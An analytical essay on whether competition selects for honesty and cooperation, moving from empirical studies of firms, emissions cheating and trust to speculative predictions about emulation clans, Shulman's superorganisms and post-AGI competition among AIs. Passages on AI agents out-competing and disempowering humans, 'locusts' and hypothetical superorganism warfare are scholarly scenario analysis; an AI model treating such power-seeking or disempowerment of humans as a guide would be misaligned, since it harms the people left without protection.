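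Alex Edmans partly addressed the problem of cause and effect in *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?* (2011) by tracking the later share returns of companies on a published list of the 100 best American employers. After he adjusted for common sources of risk, the shares returned 3.5 percentage points a year more than expected between 1984 and 2009, and 2.1 points more than those of comparable firms in the same industries. If the companies' success had merely made their employees happy, investors would already have known about that success, and the shares should not have outperformed afterwards.

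Employee satisfaction differs from honesty, since a company can treat its staff well while misleading its customers. A later study of 30 countries by Edmans and colleagues found that satisfaction predicted returns mainly where firms could hire and fire easily. The American result also matters for selection, because if investors took years to recognise the value of a good workplace, they were not directing money quickly to the firms that had one.

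*Corporate Culture* (Graham et al., 2022) surveyed executives at 1,348 North American firms. Ninety-two per cent thought a better culture would make their firm more valuable, but only 16 per cent thought their culture was where it should be. About 85 per cent believed a poor culture made employees more likely to act unethically or illegally. These are opinions, and executives may like to credit success to something they can shape. But if most executives want a better culture and few have the one they want, culture must be hard to change. That would help differences between firms last and make good cultures hard to imitate.

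### Competition and trust among workers

In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (2018), Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele made the most direct attempt to test cultural group selection among firms. They reasoned that tougher competition between firms should lead to more cooperation inside them. They measured cooperative behaviour with the survey question about whether people can be trusted.

One study began with a 2004 survey of 614 American workers. The researchers measured competition in each worker's industry by the share of sales made by firms outside the 50 largest, which was 87 per cent for used car dealers and about 1 per cent for makers of chocolate from cacao beans. Where this share was 10 percentage points higher, workers were 1.9 points more likely to say that people can usually be trusted. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for income, education, job security,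 workplace size and how well colleagues got on. It also grew with years of work experience and was absent among people just starting out, which suggests that competitive industries don't simply attract trusting people.

The next test used banking reforms that American states adopted at different times from the 1970s onward. The reforms let banks open more branches and let in banks from other states. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. In 17,455 survey answers from 41 states, trust showed no unusual trend before a state let in outside banks, began to rise about four years afterwards, and kept rising for several years.

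The estimated effect is surprisingly large. Ten years after a state introduced both kinds of reform, its share of trusting people would be about 19 percentage points higher than without them. Economists have since found that comparing early and late reformers can mislead when effects build up over time, as they seem to here, because states that have already reformed are partly treated as unaffected. Andrew Baker, David Larcker and Charles Wang re-examined a study of how the same reforms affected income inequality and found a much weaker result with newer methods. The estimate for trust needs to be checked with those methods too. Easier credit could also have made people more trusting in ways unrelated to their employers.

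The German data avoid some of these problems because they track the same people over time. Francois and colleagues used 9,103 pairs of answers that 6,447 workers gave five years apart. In about a quarter of the pairs, the worker had changed industry. Their estimate implies that a worker who moves from an industry with five equal firms to one with ten becomes about 4.5 percentage points more likely to trust people. Workers who moved to less competitive industries became less trusting, and those who stayed put hardly changed on average. Higher pay doesn't explain the result, and workers who had become more trusting were no more likely to move to a competitive industry later. But people change jobs for many reasons, and something else about the new job may have affected them.

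Finally, they ran an experiment in Paris in which players formed new pairs for each of 19 rounds of a public goods game. Each player had €10, and the shared pot grew by half. In the competitive version, a pair received its pot only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair.

| Result | Ordinary game | Competitive game |
|---|---|---|
| Typical contribution at the start | about €2 | just under €5 |
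| Typical contribution later | falls well below €1 | mostly above €6 |
| Players who said afterwards that people can be trusted | 51% | 67% |

Players who happened to meet generous partners became more trusting. Players who met generous rivals became more trusting by the same amount, even though a rival's generosity could cost them money. The players seem to have drawn conclusions about people in general rather than felt grateful to those who helped them. This matters because much of the other evidence on group competition concerns loyalty to insiders.

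It is less clear that any of this is cultural group selection. Darwinian Business' *cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018) reports the psychologist Oliver Curry's objection that almost every theory predicts more cooperation when cooperation pays more. Cooperation did pay more in the Paris game. If the other three players each contribute €10, a player who also contributes €10 ends up with €15, but one who contributes €9 loses the whole pot and keeps only €1. Tim Waring, who studies cultural evolution, replied that people can change their behaviour this quickly because they learn it from each other, and that the study is therefore evidence of selection acting on groups' cultures.

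In a university press release, *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018), Francois said that employers who can't get their staff to cooperate are likely to lose out to those who can. That would be selection among firms, but the study the release described didn't measure which firms closed or whether others copied the survivors. It shows that people may become more trusting when their firms face more competition.

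### When competition rewards cheating

Andrei Shleifer made the opposite case in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). If one factory cuts costs by employing children, its rivals have to do the same or lose customers, even if their owners hate the practice. He applied the argument to bribery, manipulated company accounts, excessive executive pay and commercial activity by universities. He argued that in each case people blame greed for conduct that competition would produce even without it. He was more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer people can better afford to act on their principles and to pay for law enforcement.

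Vehicle emissions tests illustrate the short-run problem. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

More rivals can turn an honest garage into a dishonest one. Suppose a regular customer is worth $500 a year in repairs, and a garage that passes a car that should fail its emissions test has a 1 per cent chance of a $2,000 fine, or an expected fine of $20.

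| Local market | Chance that a failed customer leaves | Expected loss from an honest test | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few other garages | 2% | $10 | Fail the car |
| Many other garages | 20% | $100 | Pass the car |

In the crowded market, inspectors would have to catch more than 5 per cent of false passes to make honesty more profitable than cheating. The garages couldn't compete freely on price, so leniency was one of their few ways to attract customers. The finding may apply less to markets where firms can win business by charging less.

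Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found a similar pattern in credit ratings, where companies usually pay for the ratings of their own bonds. As the agency Fitch took business from the two dominant agencies, those agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default.

Carmakers cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen installed software that detected laboratory tests and reduced pollution only during them. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, researchers who compared emissions on the road with the legal standards found more signs of cheating where competition was fiercer. They measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers.

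Less competition doesn't guarantee cleaner cars. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Better cleaning would have needed larger tanks of fluid, which take up boot space. Acting alone, a carmaker might have lost customers by fitting larger tanks or attracted regulators' attention by fitting small ones. By cooperating, the firms could avoid both risks.

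Hongbin Cai and Qiao Liu looked for profits that Chinese industrial firms had hidden from the tax office. In *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2009), they compared the profits firms reported with estimates of true profits based on output and costs. Reported profits rose less with estimated profits in more competitive industries, which suggests that firms there hid more. Firms in a weak position, such as those that found it hard to borrow, also seemed to hide more. An honest taxpayer in a competitive industry has less money to invest than rivals that hide profits, so selection works against it.

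### What makes honesty profitable

These results concern honesty towards different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. When someone doesn't do her share, her colleagues notice and her employer loses money, so both have reason to stop her. A driver whose polluting car passes its emissions test gains from the garage's dishonesty, while the people who breathe the fumes never deal with the garage.

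| Conduct | Who is harmed | Can they tell? | Does the customer gain? | Likely effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling stale bread | The customer | Yes, at once | No | Less of it |
| Selling diluted medicine | The customer | Rarely | No | More, unless someone tests it |
| Passing a dirty car | People nearby | Rarely | Yes | More, unless inspectors catch it |
| Hiding profits from the tax office | Other taxpayers | Only through an audit | Perhaps, through lower prices | More, unless audits are common |
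| Employing children | The children | Yes, but they have little power | Yes, through lower prices | More, unless the law forbids it |

Studies of what happens to companies after they are caught support this distinction. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin examined American firms that had published false accounts and found that damage to reputation reduced the firms' value about seven and a half times as much as legal penalties did. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly then studied firms that had broken environmental laws and found that their losses were about as large as the legal penalties. Investors and lenders avoid a firm that has deceived investors, but customers rarely leave a firm over pollution that harms other people, so almost all of the deterrent in such cases has to come from the law.

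Victims can punish a firm for fraud only if they discover it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2024) estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that only about a third of frauds at large American public companies come to light. Huck, Ruchala and Tyran report in *Competition Fosters Trust* that competition almost eliminated the problem of untrustworthy sellers in a laboratory market once buyers had a little information about the sellers. The literature review in *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* likewise concludes that competition disciplines sellers when buyers can identify the reliable ones.

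Changing who pays an inspector can also make honesty profitable. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other technicians rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. Because the researchers chose these factories at random, the experiment is stronger evidence than the comparisons between garages or industries. It shows that the same profession can be corrupt or fairly honest depending on whose approval its members need to earn their income.

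The number of competitors therefore matters less than what they compete for. Thanassoulis (2022) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model, in which markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. A specialist presumably has customers who would not leave over a small difference in price. As for emotional reactions, many people who would slightly misreport their taxes would refuse to sell a dangerous toy.

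Legal punishment can leave a dishonest firm largely intact. Volkswagen's cheating has cost it more than €30 billion, but it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in 2016, the year after American regulators exposed the fraud. A German court convicted four of its former managers in May 2025, almost ten years after the exposure. Competitors have reason to hesitate before copying Volkswagen, but the company survived with its factories, brands and most of its workforce.

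Trust inside a firm can make fraud easier. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had pairs of people roll dice in private and report the results, and paid both partners when their numbers matched. Honest reports would have matched about 17 per cent of the time, but the players reported matches in about 82 per cent of rounds. They were cooperating with each other at the experimenters' expense. An employer who needs loyal, cooperative staff will value those qualities both for building a safer car and for hiding how much it pollutes.

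## Predictions about emulation firms and clans of copies

Several writers have tried to predict which firms would win if employers could copy their staff, and how the members of those firms would treat each other and everyone else. Because the technology does not exist, they rely on reasoning from economics and evolution. We can ask whether their conclusions follow from their assumptions, and whether people in similar situations have behaved as these writers expect, but nobody can yet test the predictions themselves.

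### Hanson's economy of copied teams

Robin Hanson made the most detailed predictions in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which applies standard economics and social science to a world of emulations. He starts from the argument that copying pushes wages down to subsistence. On The Jim Rutt Show, he pointed out that wages have been close to that level for most of human history. He also estimated that the economy would double about every month, compared with every 15 years today.

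Hanson expects employers to copy the best workers, so most emulations would descend from about a thousand people, all exceptionally able and devoted to work. Firms would usually copy whole teams, whose members would work, socialise and eventually retire together. In *Help Me Imagine*, he asks readers to picture a close-knit community of up to a few hundred people who clean buildings or repair machines. In this scenario, the community did so well that five years ago somebody made a hundred exact copies of it, with the same people in the same jobs and relationships. A firm that grew this way would not need to teach its customs to new recruits.

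At any moment, most emulations would be "spurs", Hanson's term for copies that a worker makes for a job of a few hours. Afterwards a spur ends or retires to a much slower speed that costs less to run. Hanson thinks the worker would see this as a choice about whether to remember those few hours rather than whether to die.

Robin Hanson expects emulations to trust their own clan more than any other group. A member could get advice based on the lives of millions of people almost exactly like her. The law would make the clan liable for what its members do, so the clan would police them to protect its reputation. Outsiders could therefore deal with a member safely even if she felt no goodwill towards them.

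But Hanson doubts that strong clans would run the economy. Industrial societies weakened the family clans that farming societies had relied on heavily, because clans favour relatives over better-qualified strangers and discourage people from moving for work. Copies would have even stronger reasons to favour each other. At subsistence wages, hiring a clan member who gets 10 per cent less done than an available outsider could ruin a firm. Hanson therefore expects firms and cities to watch for nepotism and to avoid depending on any one clan.

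History supports this only in part. When the law gave owners little protection, Chinese villages with strong kinship networks had more private business than other villages. If courts for emulations were weak or slow, clans might remain the safest partners available.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman expects competition to produce much more tightly united groups. His argument has five steps:

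1. A firm saves each worker's state regularly and finds the moment when she was most productive. For each short job, it runs a copy from that moment and then deletes it.
2. The firm teaches thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeps those that perform best, deletes the rest and starts again from the winners.
3. It tests loyalty in the same way, by putting copies of one saved state through staged situations and inspecting their software. Every later copy of that state starts out with the same loyalties.
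4. Copies agree to deletion after a limited time, before experience can change their values, and fresh copies of the tested state replace them.
5. Groups whose members accept all this get more done, so they come to make up most of the population.

An invented example shows how much the first step could matter. A computer costs $8 an hour to rent, and an emulated accountant completes 12 tax returns in her best hour but averages four an hour over a whole day, including sleep. If she insists on living the whole day, each return costs $2. If the firm runs only her best hour, each costs 67 cents.

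Most people would presumably refuse such terms, but a firm needs only a few who would accept. Some might regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought she dies. The survey didn't cover the harder case, in which a copy dies while other copies of the same person live on.

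Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death and so would have a strong reason not to attack. For a superorganism, the loss would be no worse than its everyday deletions, because it could use the spoils to build new hardware and replace the dead. If its population doubled every month, it would recover in a little over three months.

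This is an extreme form of the combination of loyalty and aggression in Choi and Bowles's model. But the thought experiment assumes that only the attacker can rebuild. If the victim had hidden some saved files and computers, it could rebuild too, and the attacker would have sacrificed most of its members without removing its enemy.

Saved states could also help rivals keep the peace. Two superorganisms could set up joint inspection teams, limit the inspectors to short public messages, and regularly return them to an earlier state so that they forget any military secrets. Shulman thinks rivals might go on to form a single world authority, because all would have reason to fear unlimited competition. He warns that it could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

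### Would contracts do as well?

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that emulations could get most of these gains through contracts, property and trade. Before making a copy, a worker could agree to terms that set how much the copy would own and end its life when it could no longer pay to run. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them. Extending those rights to dealings within a clan would cost little by comparison.

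The same copy might be deleted under either scheme. In Shulman's, she accepts deletion because she cares about the group. In Hanson's, she agreed to the terms in advance, and if she changes her mind, somebody can presumably still switch off the computer. Hanson's contracts therefore depend less on devotion to the group, but they give great power to whoever controls the hardware. Hanson concedes that competition would select somewhat for people who accept such terms peacefully.

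He also argues that shared values become harder to maintain as groups grow. The parts of one brain share aims more closely than the members of a family or a species do, and a team shares them more closely than a nation. Shared aims don't guarantee coordination, since two copies who both want their clan to win a contract might still send the client conflicting offers. Evolution has already adapted people for loyal teamwork, so Hanson suspects that increasing loyalty further would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

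Specialised work makes it harder for a firm to keep its copies' values alike. Suppose one copy of an engineer spends ten years learning about turbines while another learns about bridges. Returning both to the original saved state would erase what they learned, but if the firm keeps both, their values may drift apart. There may be no known way to merge them into one mind with both skills, and an engineer who trained in both fields might be worse at each than a specialist.

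Under Shulman's proposal, a firm could save a new state after a worker has learned something, but it would then have to test that state's loyalty. Whether this pays depends on how many copies do the same work. If the tests cost $1 million (an invented figure), they add 10 cents per copy for a specialist with ten million copies, but $100,000 per copy for one with ten. Shulman's argument is therefore most convincing for short, standard jobs, and Hanson's for varied work that takes years to learn. Hanson accepts that copies of one trained worker would coordinate a little better than other people, but sees no reason for this to lead to groups that span a whole civilisation.

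The essayist Gwern Branwen considers biological clones in *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, drawing partly on research about identical twins. Much like Shulman, he expects clans with patience and solidarity to outgrow clans of short-sighted individualists. But he thinks clan members would disagree a good deal about politics and religion, because genes influence these views less than they influence intelligence or personality.

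Branwen is more pessimistic about relations between clans. Because a clan's members are so alike, it could learn a lot from small experiments on itself, but its discoveries might not work for anyone else. It would also have little reason to pay for tests that might help its competitors. Clans could therefore keep more of their knowledge secret than companies do now, and science would suffer. He also expects powerful clans to find it hard to reach political agreements. He is speculating about clones raised from birth, though, and emulations who share decades of memories might be more united.

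### Competition and what people value

Efficient cooperation does not guarantee that anyone enjoys life. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways in which competition between uploaded minds could remove what people value. In the first, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, because the programs do each task better. Eventually the economy might run on combinations of such programs, with no conscious minds left in it.

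In the second, conscious minds survive but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggested that pursuits such as humour, art and play may have lasted in human evolution partly because they advertise qualities that are hard to fake, such as health and intelligence. An employer who can test an emulation directly doesn't need these signals. Bostrom presented these outcomes as possibilities, and he thought only a single authority at the highest level, which he called a singleton, could reliably prevent them.

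In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated several problems that people often conflate when discussing this question. He was talking about a future with highly capable AI, but most of his distinctions also apply to emulations.

He thinks biological humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. This need not defeat human values, just as parents who can't fight can still hire a guard to protect their children. It may also be harder to make AI pursue what is good than what is easy to measure, such as clicks. Technical AI alignment research tries to solve this problem.

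Arms races are different, because everyone in them would prefer to spend less on weapons. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that agreements can prevent many such losses, although the agreements may be hard to keep.

Carlsmith considers it a harder problem that some values may themselves be a handicap. Under what the researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, a generous group can copy a ruthless rival's methods and use the resources it gains for different ends. Carlsmith doubts that this always works, because a generous group might refuse to lie or exploit people, or might have frail humans to protect. It might also devote more resources to making sure that its successors keep its values.

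Even a small handicap in growth compounds. Suppose one clan doubles every month, while another grows by 95 per cent a month because it gives away a twentieth of its growth. If they start at the same size, the first will be nearly twice as large as the second after two years and about 21 times as large after ten.

Carlsmith's extreme case is "locusts," agents that want only to grow and consume resources. Locusts might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which nobody else would do because anybody else would have a use for the galaxy. An agreement can't prevent this waste, because the locusts don't see it as a loss.

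The damage depends on whether fast growers can also take what others already have. A commenter on the published transcript put the chance that defenders will have the advantage in space at perhaps 80 per cent, and concluded that locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about a fifth. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require limits on competition, such as bans on creating locusts. But he also fears that a power strong enough to enforce such limits could become totalitarian or stop all progress.

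Carlsmith argues that about a hundred years of data is a small test of all possible political arrangements, in reply to people who take comfort from the success of liberal societies. The argument seems right, especially as the evidence that democracies have an advantage in war is disputed.

### Does rivalry between states protect citizens?

Carlsmith gave a shorter version of his talk at a workshop that month, where two other speakers disagreed about competition between states. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. Schaeffer's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), record their argument that a state's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well the state competes, so competition selects among institutions. A technology that looks harmless can then make people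 worse off if it gives an advantage to states that treat them badly.

Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on how often the winning institutions are harmful. Farming may be an example. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe says that the typical person's health and welfare probably declined after people took up farming, which also brought inequality and war. He says groups that refuse a useful technology eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to groups that did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes a 2024 paper that makes the same case, that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

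Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, spoke next. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* calls the talk a direct rebuttal. Using evolutionary game theory, Patell argued that if only two states compete, they can settle into an equilibrium that preserves their citizens' welfare. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* also presents the result as conditional.

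The number of states could affect whether protections for citizens last. Suppose every state would rather treat its citizens well, but will cut their protections as soon as any rival does. If each state has a 5 per cent chance per decade of cutting them first, protections survive the decade 90 per cent of the time with two states, but only 36 per cent of the time with twenty. Patell's result and MacInnes's argument can therefore both be right. An economy with a thousand clans would look more like MacInnes's case, and one where superorganisms had absorbed their rivals until two were left would look more like Patell's. Even then, the equilibrium would help only those whose welfare the two superorganisms still cared about.

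### Cooperation within clans, between clans and beyond them

These writers mostly expect competition to reward cooperation within a clan, though they disagree about how much. They are less confident about relations between clans. Their reasons for expecting good treatment are weakest for people outside the economy, such as humans who can no longer earn a living.

| Writer | Within the clan | Between clans | Towards those outside the economy |
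|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Strong trust, which firms limit to prevent nepotism | Contracts, liability and reputation | Property law protects humans and retired emulations |
| Shulman | Members accept deletion for the group | War, or treaties with joint inspectors | Depends on the values of the first emulations |
| Bostrom | May continue among minds without joy or consciousness | Competition, unless a singleton limits it | Depends on the singleton |
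| Carlsmith | Probably useful, so it may survive | Agreements work unless a rival wants conflict | Little reason to be kind to the weak |

Hanson expects most humans to live comfortably on their investments in the emulation economy. Emulations could rob humans, but might not want to weaken the laws that would also protect emulations' property from each other. *Gradual Disempowerment* summarises a less reassuring possibility raised by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. If AI can replace human workers and multiply quickly, competition might make basic necessities too expensive for humans and leave them too weak to defend what they own.

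History gives some support to the second view. The Spanish authorities in Peru had courts and property laws but still forced men to work in the mines. Powerful groups have often respected property among themselves while taking it from people who couldn't resist.

Better cooperation between clans might not help outsiders either. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe points out that cooperation makes the participants better off but may harm anyone they exclude, as when criminals work together more efficiently. Clans that had learned to keep agreements could use that skill to trade with humans or to divide up humans' property.

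Shulman proposes choosing and training the first emulations for benevolence, before competition becomes severe. Their kindness to outsiders would then come from the people who chose them, and it would last only if it put them at little competitive disadvantage or if the resulting superorganisms agreed to limit competition. The organiser's notes in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describe the best existing plan for protecting human interests as little more than asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold. Even if property rights hold, they will protect only people who own something.

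## Whether an emulation economy meets the conditions for selection

Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom predict different winners in an emulation economy, but each relies on competition to determine which groups last. Competition could spread good norms there, as it may have among people, only under six conditions. Groups must differ, they must pass on their norms faithfully, and those norms must affect their success. There must also be enough independent groups, mixing between them must be limited, and selection must keep up with changes in the economy. Nobody can yet measure these conditions for emulations. The conclusions about emulations below are inferences from human data and simple models, except where they are attributed to a named writer.

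### Cooperation within a clan

In the simplest model, a costly trait spreads if F_ST × b > c, where c is what cooperating costs one member and b is what each member gains when everyone cooperates. Suppose each engineer in a group could spend an hour a day maintaining software they all use, and that hour costs her $8. The table shows how much full cooperation would have to be worth to each member per day before group competition favoured it. Only the Kenyan F_ST was measured.

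| Groups that compete | F_ST | Value needed per member |
|---|---|---|
| Clans of fresh copies, some willing to help and some not | 0.99 | $8.08 |
| Clans in which either 90% or 10% of copies are willing | 0.64 | $12.50 |
| The two most different Kenyan peoples | 0.215 | $37 |
| Firms of 20 that hire at random from willing and unwilling clans | 0.05 | $160 |

New copies of one person hardly differ from each other, so almost all the variation lies between clans, the groups of copies made from different people. Competition between clans would then favour nearly any sacrifice by a member that leaves the clan better off overall.

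This result resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, with F_ST playing the part of relatedness, which is about 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for identical copies. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* (de Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier, 2013) examines bacteria that cooperate to spread across a surface. Bacteria that always cooperated could succeed only when relatedness was high, because cooperating greatly reduced their fitness and each extra cooperator added less benefit. Bacteria that regulated their cooperation gained the benefits of spreading without the large loss of fitness, and did well under a wider range of conditions.

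Clans could sustain unconditional cooperation but might still waste effort. If ten engineers can keep the software working, a thousand identical volunteers will mostly get in each other's way. Beheim and Bell's warning about the F_ST condition applies here, because extra help is worth less once there is enough of it.

Cooperation within a clan also doesn't depend on culture, because a clan with a helpful founder will start out helpful even if its members never learn a norm. Competition between clans therefore selects among the scanned people's personalities, which is closer to breeding than to cultural group selection.

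### How forking, hiring and copying change the result

Copies diverge once they have separate experiences. In the second row of the table, a tenth of the willing clan's copies have become unwilling and a tenth of the other clan's have become willing. F_ST falls to 0.64, but cooperation still only needs to be worth $12.50.

Forking threatens cooperation more when an employer chooses which copies to fork. If she picks those who finished the most individual work, she will favour copies who skipped the shared maintenance. Each round of forking then makes the clan less cooperative, even though all its members started with the same character. Eckel and colleagues found something similar in a laboratory game, where the threat of elimination raised contributions only when groups survived or failed as units.

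Hiring across clans lowers F_ST much further. If firms of 20 hire at random from willing and unwilling clans, they all end up with similar mixtures, and cooperation has to be worth $160 a day for selection to favor it. At that value, an engineer's own twentieth of the benefit covers the $8 that maintenance costs her, so she would do it anyway and competition between firms adds nothing. Firms can avoid this by recruiting only from helpful clans, if they can tell which those are.

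The effect of copying successful staff depends on whether employers copy individuals or teams. In the upstream village in the earlier example, free riders ended up richer than contributors. An outsider who tried to reproduce the village's success by copying its richest resident would get a free rider, while copying the whole village would reproduce its norms too. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams, which would make group inheritance far more exact than anything in human history. But once every firm has a copy of the same winning team, the firms no longer differ, and selection stops until new differences appear.

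### Norms between clans

For honesty towards other clans, each clan counts as an individual, and the competing groups are leagues of clans that trade mainly with each other. Suppose a clan gives up $1 million a year by not cheating its partners. If 1,000 clans form 20 leagues at random, F_ST between leagues is about 0.02. Competition between leagues would then favour honesty only if universal honesty were worth more than $50 million a year to each clan.

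Leagues could become more different from one another by checking applicants and expelling cheats. If 80 per cent of members were honest in half the leagues and 40 per cent in the rest, F_ST would rise to 0.17, and honesty would have to be worth only $6 million. Agreements between clans therefore depend on admission and punishment much more than cooperation within a clan does.

They also depend on the number of leagues. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) models people who deal repeatedly with members of their own group. When groups were small, cooperation was rare with a single group and rose as the researchers added more, but each addition made less difference. The gain followed the factor (M − 1)/M, where M is the number of groups. This factor is 0 for one group, 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten, so ten groups give most of the possible benefit.

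When the researchers divided a fixed population of 120 into more, smaller groups, cooperation increased if its benefits were low, decreased if they were intermediate, and stayed the same if they were high.

Luck also matters more when there are few groups. Suppose an honest league beats a dishonest one 60 per cent of the time. Over 101 separate contests, honest leagues would win the majority about 98 per cent of the time. But if only two leagues remain and one contest decides between them, the dishonest league has a 40 per cent chance of taking over, with no third league left to challenge it.

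### Mixing and learning local customs

Fewer than 4 per cent of people live outside their country of birth. According to *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, most migrants adopt parts of the local culture and keep parts of their own.

An emulation could move between firms as quickly as a computer can send a file, and a copy hired for an afternoon might end before learning any local customs. The next copy would start from the same saved state, with the same habits. Emulations would then carry their norms between firms as migrants carry genes between groups, so frequent hiring would reduce the differences between firms. Firms that kept their teams together for years would avoid much of this effect.

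### From New Guinea to an economy that doubles monthly

In New Guinea, a useful custom would have taken about 500 years to spread from 10% of groups to 90%, even if a fifth of the groups without it failed every 25-year generation. If a fifth of the groups without it failed every month in an emulation economy, the same spread would take about 20 months, which is 300 times as fast.

The economy would change much faster still. Robin Hanson estimates that farming economies took about a thousand years to double, so one would grow by about 40 per cent in 500 years. An economy that doubles monthly grows about a millionfold in 20 months. Group replacement would therefore be much slower relative to economic growth among emulations than it was in New Guinea.

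Some norms, such as keeping promises, probably help an economy of any size, but rules about who owns a copy, or who pays a dead copy's debts, may need constant revision. If emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people, 20 months would feel like more than 1,600 years to them, long enough for norms to change from within.

Imitation could keep up with economic growth better. If half the remaining groups adopted the norm each month, nine in ten would have it after about three months, while the economy grew ninefold. Employers could also test norms by running the same saved team under two sets of rules, which no human society can do. This would make it much easier to learn whether a norm causes success. But employers would choose norms for their own purposes, and a rule that raised profits by keeping staff obedient would pass the test as easily as one that raised profits by making them honest.

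The table compares the six conditions. Hanson is the source for the number of peasant cultures and the number of people whose copies would make up most of the emulation population.

| Condition | Among humans | Among emulations | Is it likely to hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups differ | Cultural F_ST of about 0.1 to 0.2 between peoples | Near 1 between clans, near 0 between firms with the same mix of clans | Yes between clans, less so between firms |
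| Faithful inheritance | People alter norms as they learn them | Exact for saved states, less so for what copies learn later | Yes, if firms copy whole teams |
| Norms affect success | Hard to separate from weapons, numbers and luck | Small savings matter at subsistence wages, but so do skill and control of hardware | Partly |
| Enough independent groups | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | About 1,000 clans, and far fewer leagues | Yes within clans, doubtful between them |
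| Limited mixing | Under 4% of people live abroad, and most adopt some local customs | Copies move instantly and may not last long enough to adapt | Only if teams stay together |
| Selection keeps pace | 500 to 1,000 years, or up to one doubling of a farming economy | About 20 months, or 20 doublings | Only through rapid imitation |

The conditions for cooperation within clans look easier to meet than they ever were for human groups, but those for honesty between clans look harder to meet, mainly because there would be few leagues and staff could move easily.

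### Millidge on why competition produced human values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a more hopeful case in a talk at a San Diego workshop in December 2025. He compared a future in which one AI gains all the power with one in which a vast number of AIs compete. Humans and their values are products of competition at subsistence, so he doubts the common fear that such competition would turn all the AIs in the second future into identical seekers of power and resources.

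He started with plankton as an example of how competition can produce variety. Plankton live at subsistence in fairly uniform water, yet no single best type has ever replaced the others. An organism that uses energy for one ability has less for others, so organisms specialise. When one species becomes very common, other species also face stronger selection to evolve ways of countering it.

Millidge explained human values in the same way. Affection and friendship bring an animal allies who help it when it is in trouble. Play and curiosity lead it to learn new things. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies later developed ideas such as justice, duty and liberalism, which help large numbers of people work together. Since the need to cooperate isn't unique to humans, Millidge thinks societies of AIs might arrive at similar values.

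He expects this only under certain conditions, and he described how AI populations might fail to meet several of them:

1. **Roughly equal power.** A coalition can restrain someone who is stronger than any other individual, but not someone who is stronger than everyone else combined. An AI might reach that position.
2. **Dealings that benefit both sides.** People want many things, so they can usually find something to trade. Two immortal AIs that each cared about a single, incompatible goal would have much less to offer each other.
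3. **A risk of cheating.** Many human values exist to prevent deception and betrayal. If AIs could read each other's thoughts, they might cooperate extremely well without needing those values.
4. **Memory and reputation.** Cooperation pays when agents meet again and remember what happened. Millidge expects AIs to have better memories than people.
5. **Good communication.** Agents need it to negotiate. AIs might share their internal states directly, which would be much faster than talking.
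6. **Limited computation.** A rule such as "don't steal" saves people from working out the consequences every time. An AI that could always calculate whether stealing would pay might have no use for the rule.

All of this also assumes that agents stay separate. If two AIs can merge and pursue a combination of their goals, they may not need to trade or keep promises.

Emulations would probably start out closer to meeting these conditions than other AIs, because they would have human drives and could not calculate the results of every possible betrayal. But copying could undermine the first condition fairly quickly, because a clan with a million copies and its own data centres would have little reason to fear a clan with ten.

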